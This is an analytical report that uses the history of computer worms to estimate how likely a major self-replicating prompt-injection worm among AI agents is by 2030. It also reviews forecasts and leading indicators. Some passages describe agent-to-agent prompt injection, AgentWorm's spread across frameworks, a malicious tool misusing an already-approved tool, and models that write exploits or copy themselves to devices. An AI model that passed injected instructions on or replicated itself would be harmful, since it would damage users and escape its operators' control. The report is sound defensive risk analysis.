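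| Connected devices | About 2000 | 2008 | 2008, Hydra | By January 2009, Psyb0t | Mirai, August 2016 | No | Nobody centrally |
| Smartphones | 2002 | After 2009 | June 2004, Cabir | June 2004, Cabir | XX Shenqi, August 2014 | Yes | Phone networks |
| Social networks (MySpace) | August 2003 | June 2004 | 2001, related flaw in Hotmail | October 2005 | Samy, October 2005 | No | The site's operator |
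| Google account permissions | November 2008 | October 2011 | October 2011, DeMarre | May 2017 | Google Docs worm, May 2017 | Yes | Google |
| npm | About 2010 | By March 2016 | March 2016, CERT/CC | September 2025 | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | No, beyond installing a package | The registry's owner |
| AI agents | March 2023 | 2025 | March 2024, Morris II | None known | None | – | The provider for hosted agents, nobody for agents on users' own computers |

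On four of the eight older platforms, the first recorded worm was a major one. Smaller outbreaks may have gone unnoticed, but defenders on those platforms had no series of minor incidents to learn from.

### The range and the median

| Platform | Lag from launch | Lag from adoption | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early internet | 5 years 10 months | Just under 2 years | 6 years 8 months |
| Word and email | About 9 years | About 3 years | 4 years 3 months |
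| Instant messaging | More than about 14 years | More than 11 years 3 months | More than 9 years |
| Connected devices | About 16 years | About 8 years | About 8 years |
| Smartphones | About 12 years | At most about 5 years | About 10 years |
| Social networks | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months | About 4 years |
| Google account permissions | 8 years 6 months | 5 years 7 months | 5 years 7 months |
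| npm | About 15 years | At least 9 years 6 months | 9 years 6 months |
| AI agents, so far | 3 years 8 months | 1 to 2 years | 2 years 9 months |

The median lag from launch is about ten and a half years, halfway between the fourth and fifth shortest of the eight lags, which are 9 and 12 years. Instant messaging is in the upper half however long its lag turns out to be.

Counted from adoption, the median is four to five years. It can't be more exact because the smartphone figure is only an upper limit.

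Both medians depend on which events count as major. Concept, the Reuters shutdown, the Carna census and the Spanish phone worms are earlier, borderline events, and counting all four would shorten the lags considerably. XX Shenqi, the Google Docs worm and Shai-Hulud are classed as major on the basis of rough estimates. If none of these three qualifies, their platforms should stay in the comparison as censored cases with even longer lags.

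| Events counted as major | Lag from launch | Lag from adoption |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 2 to at least 16 years, median 10½ | 1 to at least 11 years, median 4 to 5 |
| Four borderline events added | 2 to 15 years, median 7 | From before adoption to at least 9½ years, median 3 |
| Only Morris, Melissa, Samy and Mirai | 2 to at least 24 years, median at least 15 | 1 to at least 15 years, median at least 9 |

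Counting only the worms that spread without a click (Morris, Samy, Mirai and Shai-Hulud) hardly changes the medians, which are then about 10 years from launch and 5 from adoption. In this small sample, the need for a click does not explain how long a platform went before its first major worm.

### Warning times

The median warning time is about seven years. Every platform had ample warning that this general kind of attack was possible, but the warnings differed greatly in quality. The four-year figure for social networks is counted from a flaw in Hotmail rather than from a worm, and the eight-year figure for connected devices falls to three and a half if counted from the Carna results. If Samy is given no warning time and Mirai three and a half years, the median falls to about six years.

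DeMarre and CERT/CC each described the coming worm quite accurately, and the attacks came five and a half and nine and a half years later, respectively. The precision of the warnings did not bring the attacks any sooner, and defenders could easily have taken each quiet year as a sign that the warning was exaggerated.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

New platforms have not consistently got their first major worm sooner, even though attackers have better tools than they had in 1988 and far more machines to attack. The lag was almost six years for Morris and only two for Samy, but the other cases don't fit a pattern of shorter lags over time.

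A simple test for a trend is to compare each platform's lag with that of every later platform, which gives 28 pairs for the eight platforms. Counting from launch, the later platform had the longer lag in 14 pairs and the shorter lag in 12, about the split expected by chance. The other two pairs are undecided because the lag for instant messaging has no known end.

Counted from adoption, the lags tended to get longer. If the smartphone lag was close to five years, the later platform had the longer lag in 19 of the 28 pairs and the shorter lag in 8. The remaining pair, instant messaging and npm, is undecided because both lags are minimum figures. Eight cases in random order would show a trend at least this strong, in either direction, about once in every four or five tries. The sample therefore gives no support for shrinking lags, though it is too small to rule out a moderate trend in either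 direction.

Recent platforms would also distort any such trend if they were added only after their first major worm, because only those with short lags could be included. A platform launched in 2018, for example, could have a lag of at most eight years today. Lags would therefore appear to shrink over time even if they were not.

### Biases in the sample

The list probably omits an unknown number of platforms that people have forgotten because they never had a major worm. If it omits just two that each went more than 16 years without one, the median lag from launch should be about 13 years instead of ten and a half.

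Leaving out censored cases has a similar effect. Without instant messaging, the median from launch falls to 9 years. Instant messaging is in the comparison partly because experts loudly predicted a disaster there. A platform that nobody worried about or attacked would have been much harder to find.

Hindsight can influence the choice of start dates, but this affects the median less than the extremes. Dating Word and email from the 1997 versions of Word and Outlook cuts their lag from nine years to two, but the median lag from launch falls only from 10½ years to just over 10. MySpace's lag from adoption, already the shortest, falls to three months if we use the later of its two possible adoption dates.

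The first two biases make the median too short. Hindsight could bias it in either direction, although someone who already knows when the worm arrived may be tempted to date adoption just before it. For platforms in general, ten and a half years from launch is therefore more likely too low than too high.

### Seventeen major worms, nearly all before 2009

A lag ends with the first major worm and leaves out everything that follows. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI, lists 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004, one each from 2007 and 2008, and two from 2017.

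The list comes from Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent who studies the cost of large cyberattacks. An attack qualifies if it hit a significant number of companies and a public source put the damage above $800 million. "Major" therefore means something different here. For example, the list includes SQL Slammer, which infected about 75,000 machines.

Melissa, which spread by email, is the only worm on the list that was also its platform's first major worm. Twelve others on the list followed by the end of 2004, and most of them also spread by email.

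Halstead and Righetti attribute the later decline mainly to better security. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a mail filter that was catching more than 90% of spam by the following year. It also began releasing fixes on a regular schedule, citing the worms as the reason. In 2004 a change to the default update settings in Windows XP raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5% to 90%.

Later attacks also took more work. A study by Calleja and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti cite, estimated that the average piece of malware in its sample took about one person-month to write in 2000 and ten by 2018. It put ILOVEYOU at two person-weeks and MyDoom, a 2004 email worm, at eight person-months. Halstead and Righetti think that WannaCry and NotPetya, the two 2017 worms, each took at least a person-year from people with the skills of a state agency.

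Their explanation fits the change in who was responsible. Individuals with modest skills probably wrote most of the early worms. Criminal groups were behind those of 2007 and 2008, and states were behind those of 2017. But as with Kelvir, some attackers who could cause a large disruption preferred not to attract attention. Conficker, the 2008 worm, infected about 10 million machines, but its creators never used them for a significant attack because they feared prosecution.

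The dataset probably exaggerates the decline. Many of the largest early damage claims came from one security firm, Mi2g, which published them about twenty years ago. An attack is listed only if someone published a large damage claim for it, so a period when one firm was producing such claims freely will look worse than a period without such a firm. Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think the bias in the figures changed over time, but Mi2g's role is one. Their infection counts are better evidence because they don't depend on Mi2g, and they show that several of the early worms infected more than a million machines.

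The list also misses most attacks outside email and Windows. It omits Koobface and has no worm between 2008 and 2017, although worms struck Twitter, Chinese smartphones and connected devices in those years. Filters and automatic updates made email and Windows much safer, but attackers found newer platforms that had neither. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) extends the list to 24 attacks of all kinds, but it includes no worm after 2017 and ends in 2024, before Shai-Hulud.

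### WannaCry and NotPetya

Worms returned to Windows in 2017 because of a leak. The US National Security Agency had developed exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and kept them secret for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them that April. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that could spread without anyone clicking on anything.

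WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment, apparently to raise money for North Korea. It infected about 230,000 computers in around seven hours before a security researcher found and triggered an off switch in its code. Until then, the number of infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, which is close to Mirai's early pace and slower than Code Red's in 2001, so the worms themselves had not become faster either.

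NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, also encrypted files, but paying the ransom did not recover them. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it infected about 670,000 machines, three-quarters of them in Ukraine. The figure is shaky because it depends on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. The worm also spread to international companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, and even harmed companies in Russia.

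Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw one to two months before the attacks. Many organisations had installed it, which limited the damage, but hundreds of thousands of machines were still exposed.

The nine-year gap between Conficker and WannaCry ended because attackers acquired leaked tools that only a few states could have built. Windows had not changed in a way that made a worm more likely in spring 2017. A forecast based on the number of years without a major worm would have put the risk at its lowest just before the leak. Similarly, npm had a weakness that was public for years before someone used it.

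### Why the damage figures are weak

The most expensive worms on record are supposedly SoBig and MyDoom, email worms from 2003 and 2004. Johansmeyer estimates that each caused about $73 billion in losses in 2025 dollars, but neither estimate has a published method. Together they make up about 41% of the losses from all 24 attacks in the dataset.

Johansmeyer is open about this. He collected 93 estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular articles that may have copied one another, and chose among the estimates largely by judgement. In *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, an article on an earlier version of the collection, he described information about the methods as "virtually non-existent", a passage Halstead and Righetti quote. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates for SoBig alone ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

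The dispute is largely about Mi2g. Johansmeyer treats it as an expert source and uses its figures to choose between competing estimates. He also takes other experts' criticism of it as a sign of credibility, which is hard to accept because the critics were accusing it of exaggeration. Halstead and Righetti point out that a security firm gets attention by publishing large numbers. They also compare Mi2g's figures with an annual survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI. Mi2g's figures imply that damage from significant attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in the survey grew 1.6-fold. If Mi2g's total had grown at the survey's rate, it would have been about $4 billion in 2003 instead of $120 billion.

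The survey also had flaws, because organisations calculated costs differently and some did not report every intrusion. But those flaws are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference, so Halstead and Righetti are probably right that the early figures could be ten or more times too high.

For Melissa, Johansmeyer uses a damage estimate of $1.3 billion and rejects the $80 million figure from the criminal case as an outlier. Smith's plea agreement gave the damage as "more than" $80 million, which is a minimum. It therefore does not disprove the $1.3 billion estimate, but nothing published supports that estimate.

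High figures do less harm to Johansmeyer's own argument that cyberattacks cost less than people fear. The inflated losses over 27 years only slightly exceed the $320 billion that natural disasters cost in 2024, and the true losses would be lower. The figures are much less suitable for ranking worms or estimating what the next one might cost.

The estimates for 2017 have a better basis. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mostly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found eight companies outside Ukraine that reported direct losses totaling $1.8 billion. They then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that weren't customers, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The total could be too high because competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it excludes governments and all Ukrainian companies.

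A second method starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, and gives a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti give this estimate less weight and settle on about $10 billion. Any total in dollars also understates the harm to Ukrainians, whose incomes were far lower than in most other affected countries.

They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, and they consider anything up to $4 billion credible. The upper limit assumes that each infection cost as much as one with NotPetya, which did more damage to the machines it hit. The $1 billion figure is scaled up from losses at English hospitals, which are themselves uncertain. Two estimates for the English health service, £5.9 million and £92 million, differ by a factor of about 15, partly because the lower one covers only hospitals and specialist care.

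These two worms may still have been the most expensive cyberattacks ever, as Halstead and Righetti suggest. That ranking depends on discounting the cost estimates for SoBig and MyDoom, which seems reasonable. For earlier worms, the number of machines infected and the services that went offline are much more reliable measures of damage than cost.

### What separates the platforms with no major worm

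Of the eight older platforms, only instant messaging has had no confirmed major worm, though the iPhone would be a second if it were counted separately. Two examples are too few to establish a cause, but they can rule out some simple explanations.

A central operator is not enough to prevent a major worm. An operator could block an outbreak centrally on five of the eight platforms, and four of those five still had a major worm, as did all three platforms without central control. The median lag from launch was 12 years with central control and 9 without, but one more case could erase that difference. Central control did shorten outbreaks. Google stopped the worm on its platform within an hour, while Mirai's descendants are still spreading.

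Size does not distinguish them either. MSN Messenger had more than 155 million monthly users at the height of the worm warnings, about five times as many as MySpace had when the Samy worm spread. Experts' warnings about instant messaging were also at least as strong, and they predicted a disaster for years.

Operators' actions before an attack are a more promising explanation. In February 2005 Microsoft locked users out of MSN Messenger until they had repaired a dangerous flaw. Apple tightly restricted what iPhone owners could install. But Google still let apps use misleading names after DeMarre's warning, and npm kept automatic installation scripts after Saccone's demonstration. Both companies chose to rely on responding quickly to attacks, and both then had a major worm.

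Luck and the attackers' aims also mattered. Microsoft had only days to act in 2005, and many people who wrote messaging worms wanted small, profitable outbreaks. On both MySpace and the early internet, someone was willing to let a program spread without a reliable way to stop it. An operator can close a known hole but can't control whether such a person exploits it first.

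## What the record implies for a serious incident among AI agents

Seven of the eight older platforms eventually had a major worm. Counting from launch, the eight went a total of about 82 years without one. These totals allow a rough estimate of the risk to AI agents, but different dates and definitions could easily halve or double the estimate.

### The hazard rate from past platforms

The hazard rate is the number of first major worms divided by the total years that platforms spent at risk of one. A platform stops adding years to this total once it has had its first major worm. Censored platforms, those that had no major worm during the period observed, add all their observed years.

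In an invented example, six platforms went a combined 60 years before their first major worms, a rate of 0.1 a year. If the rate is constant, the chance of a worm within t years is 1 − exp(−rate × t), or 9.5% for one year. Including three more platforms that each went 15 years without a major worm lowers the rate to 6 in 105 years and the one-year chance to 5.6%. Leaving those three out would therefore overstate the one-year risk by about 70%.

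The real lags total about 82 years measured from launch, including 14 for instant messaging, or about 46 years measured from adoption. AI agents are also a censored case, so the total should include the time they have gone without a serious incident.

| Start date for AI agents | Lags used for comparison | First major worms | Platform-years at risk | Chance within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
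|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, first tool-using agents | From launch | 7 | 86 | 8% | 22% | 33% |
| 2025, wide use of coding agents | From adoption | 7 | 47 | 14% | 36% | Just over 50% |
| Early 2026, OpenClaw and Moltbook | From adoption | 7 | 47 | 14% | 36% | Just over 50% |

The last two rows match because a constant rate does not depend on a platform's age. The start date matters mainly because it determines whether launch or adoption is the fairer comparison.

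### Where the method fails

The rate of major worms was not constant. The older platforms spent a combined 37 years or so between launch and adoption, and none had a major worm in that time. At the average rate from launch, they would have had about three. Hindsight in choosing the adoption dates may explain part of this difference, and a platform with few users can hardly have 100,000 infections. Even so, the average rate from launch combines safe early years with dangerous later ones, so it is probably too low for a widely used platform and too high for one with few users.

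The rate of major worms looks steadier after adoption. Two came within two years of adoption, in about 15 platform-years (13% a year), and five came in the 30 platform-years after that (16% a year). The rate measured from adoption is therefore the better guide for agents already in wide use. Agents that exchange messages with strangers' agents may not be in wide use yet, in which case their present risk is lower but could rise quickly.

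Seven worms is also a small sample. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2 times the estimate. For the adoption figure, that means a 16% to 60% chance over three years.

The real uncertainty is wider because the cases were not independent. Attackers copied one another, and one event can raise the risk on several platforms at once. The record may also omit some platforms. Adding two that each went 16 years without a major worm would reduce the launch figure from 8% a year to just under 6%.

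The definition of a serious incident makes as much difference as the start date. The following figures all count from launch.

| What counts | Older platforms affected | Platform-years at risk, including agents | Chance within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded worm in the wild | 8 | 56 | 13% | 35% |
| Major worms, including the four borderline events | 8 | 66 | 11% | 30% |
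| Major worms as in the main comparison | 7 | 86 | 8% | 22% |
| Only Morris, Melissa, Samy and Mirai | 4 | 109 | 4% | 10% |

The first row is probably too low, because small outbreaks often go unrecorded.

### A question that people could settle

A forecast is hard to judge later unless it specifies what would count. Two existing questions are useful templates. To resolve yes, Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* requires an AI system to copy itself to at least 50 devices before 2030. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a prediction market that settles the same way, gives the full conditions. At least ten of the devices must belong to someone else, and at least one copy must copy itself again. Accidental releases count, as do attacks that need a victim to click on a link.

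An older Manifold market, *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, required a chain of three computers in which AI software on each one installed itself on the next against the owner's will. Traders gave this a 12% chance in December 2024.

For AI agents, a suitable question would be: *will a self-replicating prompt injection cause a major worm among AI agents before 1 January 2030?* The answer is yes if all of these conditions hold:

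- The injection passes through at least three agents in a row, each with a different owner, and none of the owners agreed to a test.
- It infects at least 100,000 agents, or it leads at least ten organisations, or one service with a million monthly users, to switch off email, agents or another important system for an hour or more.
- It would not have spread just as well without AI agents.
- The operator of an affected system, a national cybersecurity agency or two independent security companies confirm these facts by 30 June 2030. If their counts differ, the median applies.

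Accidents count, and so do attacks that need a user to click something. The minimum of ten organisations is a judgement, but Halstead and Righetti report that more than ten victim companies would plausibly be "significant" under the rules of Johansmeyer's dataset. The Reuters shutdown of 2005 would be too small to meet the second condition, and ChainDrop would fail the third because it did not depend on agents.

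Based on the past record, the probability of a serious incident among AI agents is 22% if agents are like newly launched platforms, or 36% if they are already in wide use.

### Reasons to expect a worm sooner

An agent can read and act on a stranger's message before its owner has seen it, so an outbreak could spread as fast as the Samy worm, which reached about a million MySpace profiles in less than a day. But platforms whose first major worm needed no click from a user did not get that worm noticeably sooner than other platforms did, and one such worm, Mirai, took about 16 years to appear.

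**Many connected services.** A single agent may have access to its owner's email, files and chat accounts. Mitchell Spicer of the company Revelion AI argues in *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) that more connections give an attacker more routes. Melissa supports this argument, because it became possible once a program in Word could operate Outlook. But no major worm followed when Microsoft and Yahoo linked their messaging services in 2006.

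Linking the messaging services gave a worm more people to reach, whereas connecting Word to Outlook also let a worm send mail without the user's help. Agents are more like Word and Outlook, so this argument deserves some weight.

Spicer's main concern is that AI could make it easier for attackers to find weaknesses. Strong evidence supports this. Halstead and Righetti describe a test in which Anthropic asked two of its models to write working exploits for the same flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the later Claude Mythos succeeded 181 times. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

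The closest precedent for better tools leading to a worm is the Shadow Brokers leak, which was followed by WannaCry and NotPetya within three months. However, the first major worms on most platforms did not depend on better tools. Morris wrote his worm in about a month, and the weakness in npm was public for nine and a half years before a worm exploited it. A self-replicating prompt injection is text, so it may not need a rare software exploit. Better tools would matter mainly by letting more people attempt one.

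Halstead and Righetti think AI will probably raise the risk of worms in the first weeks and months after a new capability becomes available, because users take time to install patches. They are unsure of the longer-term effect, since developers could also use AI to find flaws before releasing their software.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

A company that hosts agents can block infected messages or suspend the agents. But as MSN Messenger and the Google Docs worm showed, central control lengthens the lag before a first major worm only if operators fix weaknesses before an attack. It would also do little to protect OpenClaw agents, which run on their owners' computers.

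OpenAI plans to train future models to resist self-replicating prompt injections. The nearest precedent is Microsoft's 2004 change to Windows XP's update settings, after which major Windows worms became rare. But Microsoft made that change after years of damaging worms, and it controlled the software on nearly all the computers at risk, which no company does for AI agents.

Training also does not limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds. Cross reports that outside commentators want companies to restrict which agents can write to files or send messages, in addition to training them. These restrictions would help even when a model fails to recognise an attack.

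An unreliable attack on AI agents could still spread widely. Laboratory attacks on agents often fail, and their instructions weaken as agents reword them. But in Pew's small survey, only about a quarter of the people who received ILOVEYOU said they had opened it, and it still spread around the world in a day because each infected computer emailed everyone in its user's address book.

An agent worm that infected only 5% of the agents it reached could keep spreading if each infected agent reached more than 20 others. A worm's unreliability is therefore a strong defence only where agents have few contacts or the success rate is extremely low.

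Professional criminals may prefer to attack a few rich targets because this can be more profitable than releasing a worm. Halstead and Righetti note that WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of mistakes in how it collected ransoms. North Korea stole $81 million in an attack on Bangladesh's central bank, and later up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

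Large outbreaks also attract the police. The DarkSide group's attack on an American fuel pipeline was not a worm, but it caused a diplomatic incident, and Russia arrested the group despite rarely prosecuting cybercriminals.

Kelvir's deliberately small outbreaks fit this argument. But Morris, Samy and XX Shenqi's creator were not trying to make money. Halstead and Righetti found a clear financial motive for only about a quarter of the 17 major worms on their list. Better opportunities elsewhere may keep professionals away, but one person who wants attention or makes a mistake can still cause a first major worm.

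The best reason to expect a shorter lag is the larger number of capable attackers, and the best reason to expect a longer one is early action to make agents harder to infect. Nobody has measured how much either will matter. Past cases therefore give no strong reason to move far from the adoption-based estimate of a little over a one-in-three chance of a serious incident by the end of 2029.

### What GovAI's survey measured

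The most detailed published forecast, by Halstead and Righetti, is about ordinary computers rather than AI agents. They studied worms that encrypt, erase or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. They excluded worms that can change their own code after release, so their estimates do not cover self-replicating prompt injections or model-driven worms that adapt this way.

They asked how the risk would change if AI helped more people write "elite exploits", which need no action by the victim, give the attacker a high level of control and work on more than 10 million systems. In their scenario, a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one with three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

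The researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute invited 33 people to take part and paid them about $700 each on average. The respondents were cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, 8 of them experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, only 4 of them experts.

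Halstead and Righetti's risk model divides attackers into five classes. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members are capable of an attack by the chance that at least one would be willing. They combine the results as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅), where each p is one class's chance of attacking that year. For example, if two classes had chances of 10% and 20%, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Multiplying the combined chance by the likely damage gives the expected loss.

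The second wave showed how much the estimates of willingness varied.

| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State-level team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

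Each figure is the probability that at least one member of the class is willing within a year, so it depends on how many such attackers exist. Halstead and Righetti say they should perhaps have estimated the number of attackers separately. The formula also treats the classes as independent, although one leaked exploit could enable several of them at once.

The high figures for individuals would be misleading if applied to a single platform. If the chance of someone using npm's public weakness for a worm had been 85% each year, nine years without one would have been almost impossible. Many people are probably willing to release a worm somewhere, but far fewer will choose any particular platform or weakness. An estimate of the risk to AI agents would therefore need a separate figure for how many attackers are interested in agents.

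In the first wave, the median expert's estimates imply about a 12% chance of a data-damaging worm causing at least $10 billion in losses in 2026, assuming no further AI progress. In the scenario where elite exploits are easier to access, the chance rose to 41%. For the median superforecaster, it rose from about 5% to 15%. Both groups therefore expected the risk to rise three- or fourfold in the scenario, though they disagreed about its level.

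Their estimates of total damage are less convincing. The median expert expected all data-damaging worms to cause about $15 billion in losses in 2026 if AI made no further progress, and the median superforecaster expected about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider both estimates implausible because past attacks imply only about $1 billion a year. The respondents also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since many questions concerned a hypothetical scenario and nobody could score the answers.

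Halstead and Righetti also calculated a base rate of about 13% a year from two data-damaging worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion in losses. But both worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, depended on the same leak. If they count as one event, the rate falls to about 6%.

The survey's forecast of when AI would make elite exploits this accessible now looks too late. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives a median of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while their main text gives 2032 and 2030. They now say these dates "appear conservative" because models became much better at writing exploits in 2026. They did not conclude that any model met their standard, but found it difficult to rule out that an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

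### Predictions of an AI worm

Two predictions from 2026 are about agents infecting other agents. Lemmer-Webber (2026) made the earlier one on 5 March in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, after an attack on Cline had installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines. Lemmer-Webber expected the first worm to start in an open-source project that used AI to write or review code, spread to other projects with stolen credentials, and vary its methods, which would make it harder to detect.

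ChainDrop, five months later, partly matches the prediction. It spread through open-source packages and tampered with AI coding tools, but it did not need agents to spread. Nine months after the prediction, no public account describes the worm Lemmer-Webber expected. "Months away" has no exact deadline, but Lemmer-Webber already seems to have expected the worm too soon.

*I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (Miessler, 18 August 2026) gives the clearest forecast of a self-replicating prompt injection. Miessler thinks such a worm could spread through email and messages and be the first big AI attack. He expects conditions to become favourable in late 2026 or early 2027, as more people let AI read their mail and openly available models catch up with the strongest commercial ones. He predicts this kind of attack "will hit soon" but gives no probability or final date.

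Other forecasts concern AI systems that copy themselves to new machines. The Metaculus question had no forecasts in January 2025. The linked Manifold market stood at 82% that month and again in April, when it had 18 traders. Those prices are now more than a year and a half old and came from a small play-money market.

An 82% chance between April 2025 and the end of 2029 implies a risk of about 31% a year. This is more than twice the adoption-based estimate for agents, but the two figures are for different events. An AI system has to reach only 50 devices to qualify under the market's terms, and text passing between agents already running on those devices would probably not qualify.

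Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) is about when a model will first be able to replicate itself, not when an outbreak will happen. In February 2025 the median forecast was November 2026, from only two forecasters.

Anthropic's October 2026 warning is also about capability. Zhou and Freeman wrote that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across cheap connected devices. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They expected worms that carry small models to become possible soon after the end of 2026, but did not predict when someone would release one.

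IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports a broader warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that rogue agents could take over the internet. Such a takeover could happen without a prompt injection, and a prompt injection worm could cause serious damage well short of a takeover.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Probability or timing | About self-replicating prompt injections? |
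|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | January and April 2025 | AI copies itself to 50 devices before 2030 | 82% | No |
| Halstead and Righetti's survey, no further AI progress | July and August 2025 | Worm causes $10 billion in damage in 2026 | About 12% (experts), 5% (superforecasters) | No |
| Lemmer-Webber | March 2026 | Worm starts among AI coding tools | "Months away, if that" | Partly |
| Miessler | August 2026 | Worm spreads through agents that read messages | Conditions ripe in late 2026 or early 2027 | Yes |
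| Zhou and Freeman | October 2026 | Small models can copy themselves to cheap devices | "Months away" | No |

Sceptics have mostly objected to the tone of these warnings without offering rival probabilities. クラウド Watch's *Anthropicが「AIワーム」を予告 「恐怖をあおる」との批判も* (2026) reports criticism that Anthropic was stoking fear. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. If Bonifacic is right, the record of older platforms, most of which eventually had a major worm, becomes a better guide to AI agents.

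## Which early signs to watch

The estimated chance of a major AI agent worm by the end of 2029, a little over one in three, is based on how long other platforms went without one, so it changes only slowly as the years pass. Forecasters can react faster if they follow leading indicators, measurable things that change before the event being forecast. A good indicator would have changed before past major worms and stayed steady on platforms that had none. Six candidates for AI agents meet this standard to very different degrees, and several have no proper published figure.

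### Agents that read strangers' text and act without approval

A self-replicating prompt injection needs an agent that reads content from strangers and can then send or write something without asking its user. The number of such agents limits how far a worm could spread, and it has to grow before a large outbreak is possible. Nobody publishes that number, but two studies cover parts of it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching it, but an interruption cannot recall a message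 that the agent has already sent.

Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. These figures are only weakly reassuring, because a worm needs just a few such actions from each agent. User approval doesn't always prevent misuse either. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious tool misused another tool that the user had already approved.

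The second study, *How are AI Agents used?* from the UK's AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 public tools that connect agents to outside services such as calendars and browsers. Tools that take actions, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads in the 16 months to February 2026. General-purpose tools for open environments such as the web made up half of downloads. As with npm packages, downloads don't measure how many agents are in use.

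This indicator would have given about two years' notice of Melissa, because the 1997 versions of Word and Outlook were the first that could send a document without the user's help. On npm it would have been a false alarm for more than nine years, because packages could run installation scripts automatically all that time. Like the market-share threshold for phone viruses, it shows when a large outbreak becomes possible but not when one will happen.

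### Concentration on a few models and frameworks

If most agents run on the same model or the same framework (the software that connects a model to its tools), an attack that works on one will probably work on most of the others. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known version of this argument, about Microsoft, when Windows accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States.

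Geer and colleagues argued that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and essential, such as airport flight control, or if it cascades, with each infected computer attacking the next. A government can heavily guard a few unique systems, but not millions of home and office computers. Spare computers don't help, because they have the same flaws. That leaves diversity as the main protection, so they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. Their publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, but readers can judge the argument without relying on the publisher's motives.

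Schneier (2010), a co-author of the paper, later qualified it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, pointing out that computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. He also argued that two systems are little better than one, and that a network using both is open to attacks on either.

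Others objected to the cost of running a mix of systems. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith compared companies to airlines, which buy few types of aircraft even though one design fault could ground the whole fleet. Bradner (2004) accepted that using ten unrelated operating systems would limit an attack to about a tenth of an organisation's machines, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three.

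A report from a workshop for the US Air Force (Schneider 2008, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*) concludes that uniform software makes attacks on shared programming flaws worse but helps against attacks that exploit bad settings, because experts can choose one safe configuration for everyone. The workshop suggested countering the shared flaws by making small random changes to each copy of a program. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, later defended combining a single configuration with these random changes as a sensible policy.

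The AgentWorm results support several of these objections. In the projected outbreak, each infected agent infected about three others. If half of all agents ran an immune framework and agents mixed at random, each infected agent would infect about 1.6 others, so the outbreak would keep growing. The vulnerable framework's share would have to fall below about 32% to stop it. The half assumed to be immune probably would not be, since an adapted attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a different framework.

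The argument about settings applies even more strongly to AI agents. Most OpenClaw agents probably run without the sandbox that stopped AgentWorm, so turning it on by default could protect a large share of them. Random changes to each copy look less promising for language models, because they defeat attacks that depend on exact technical details, and a model can follow the same instruction in many wordings.

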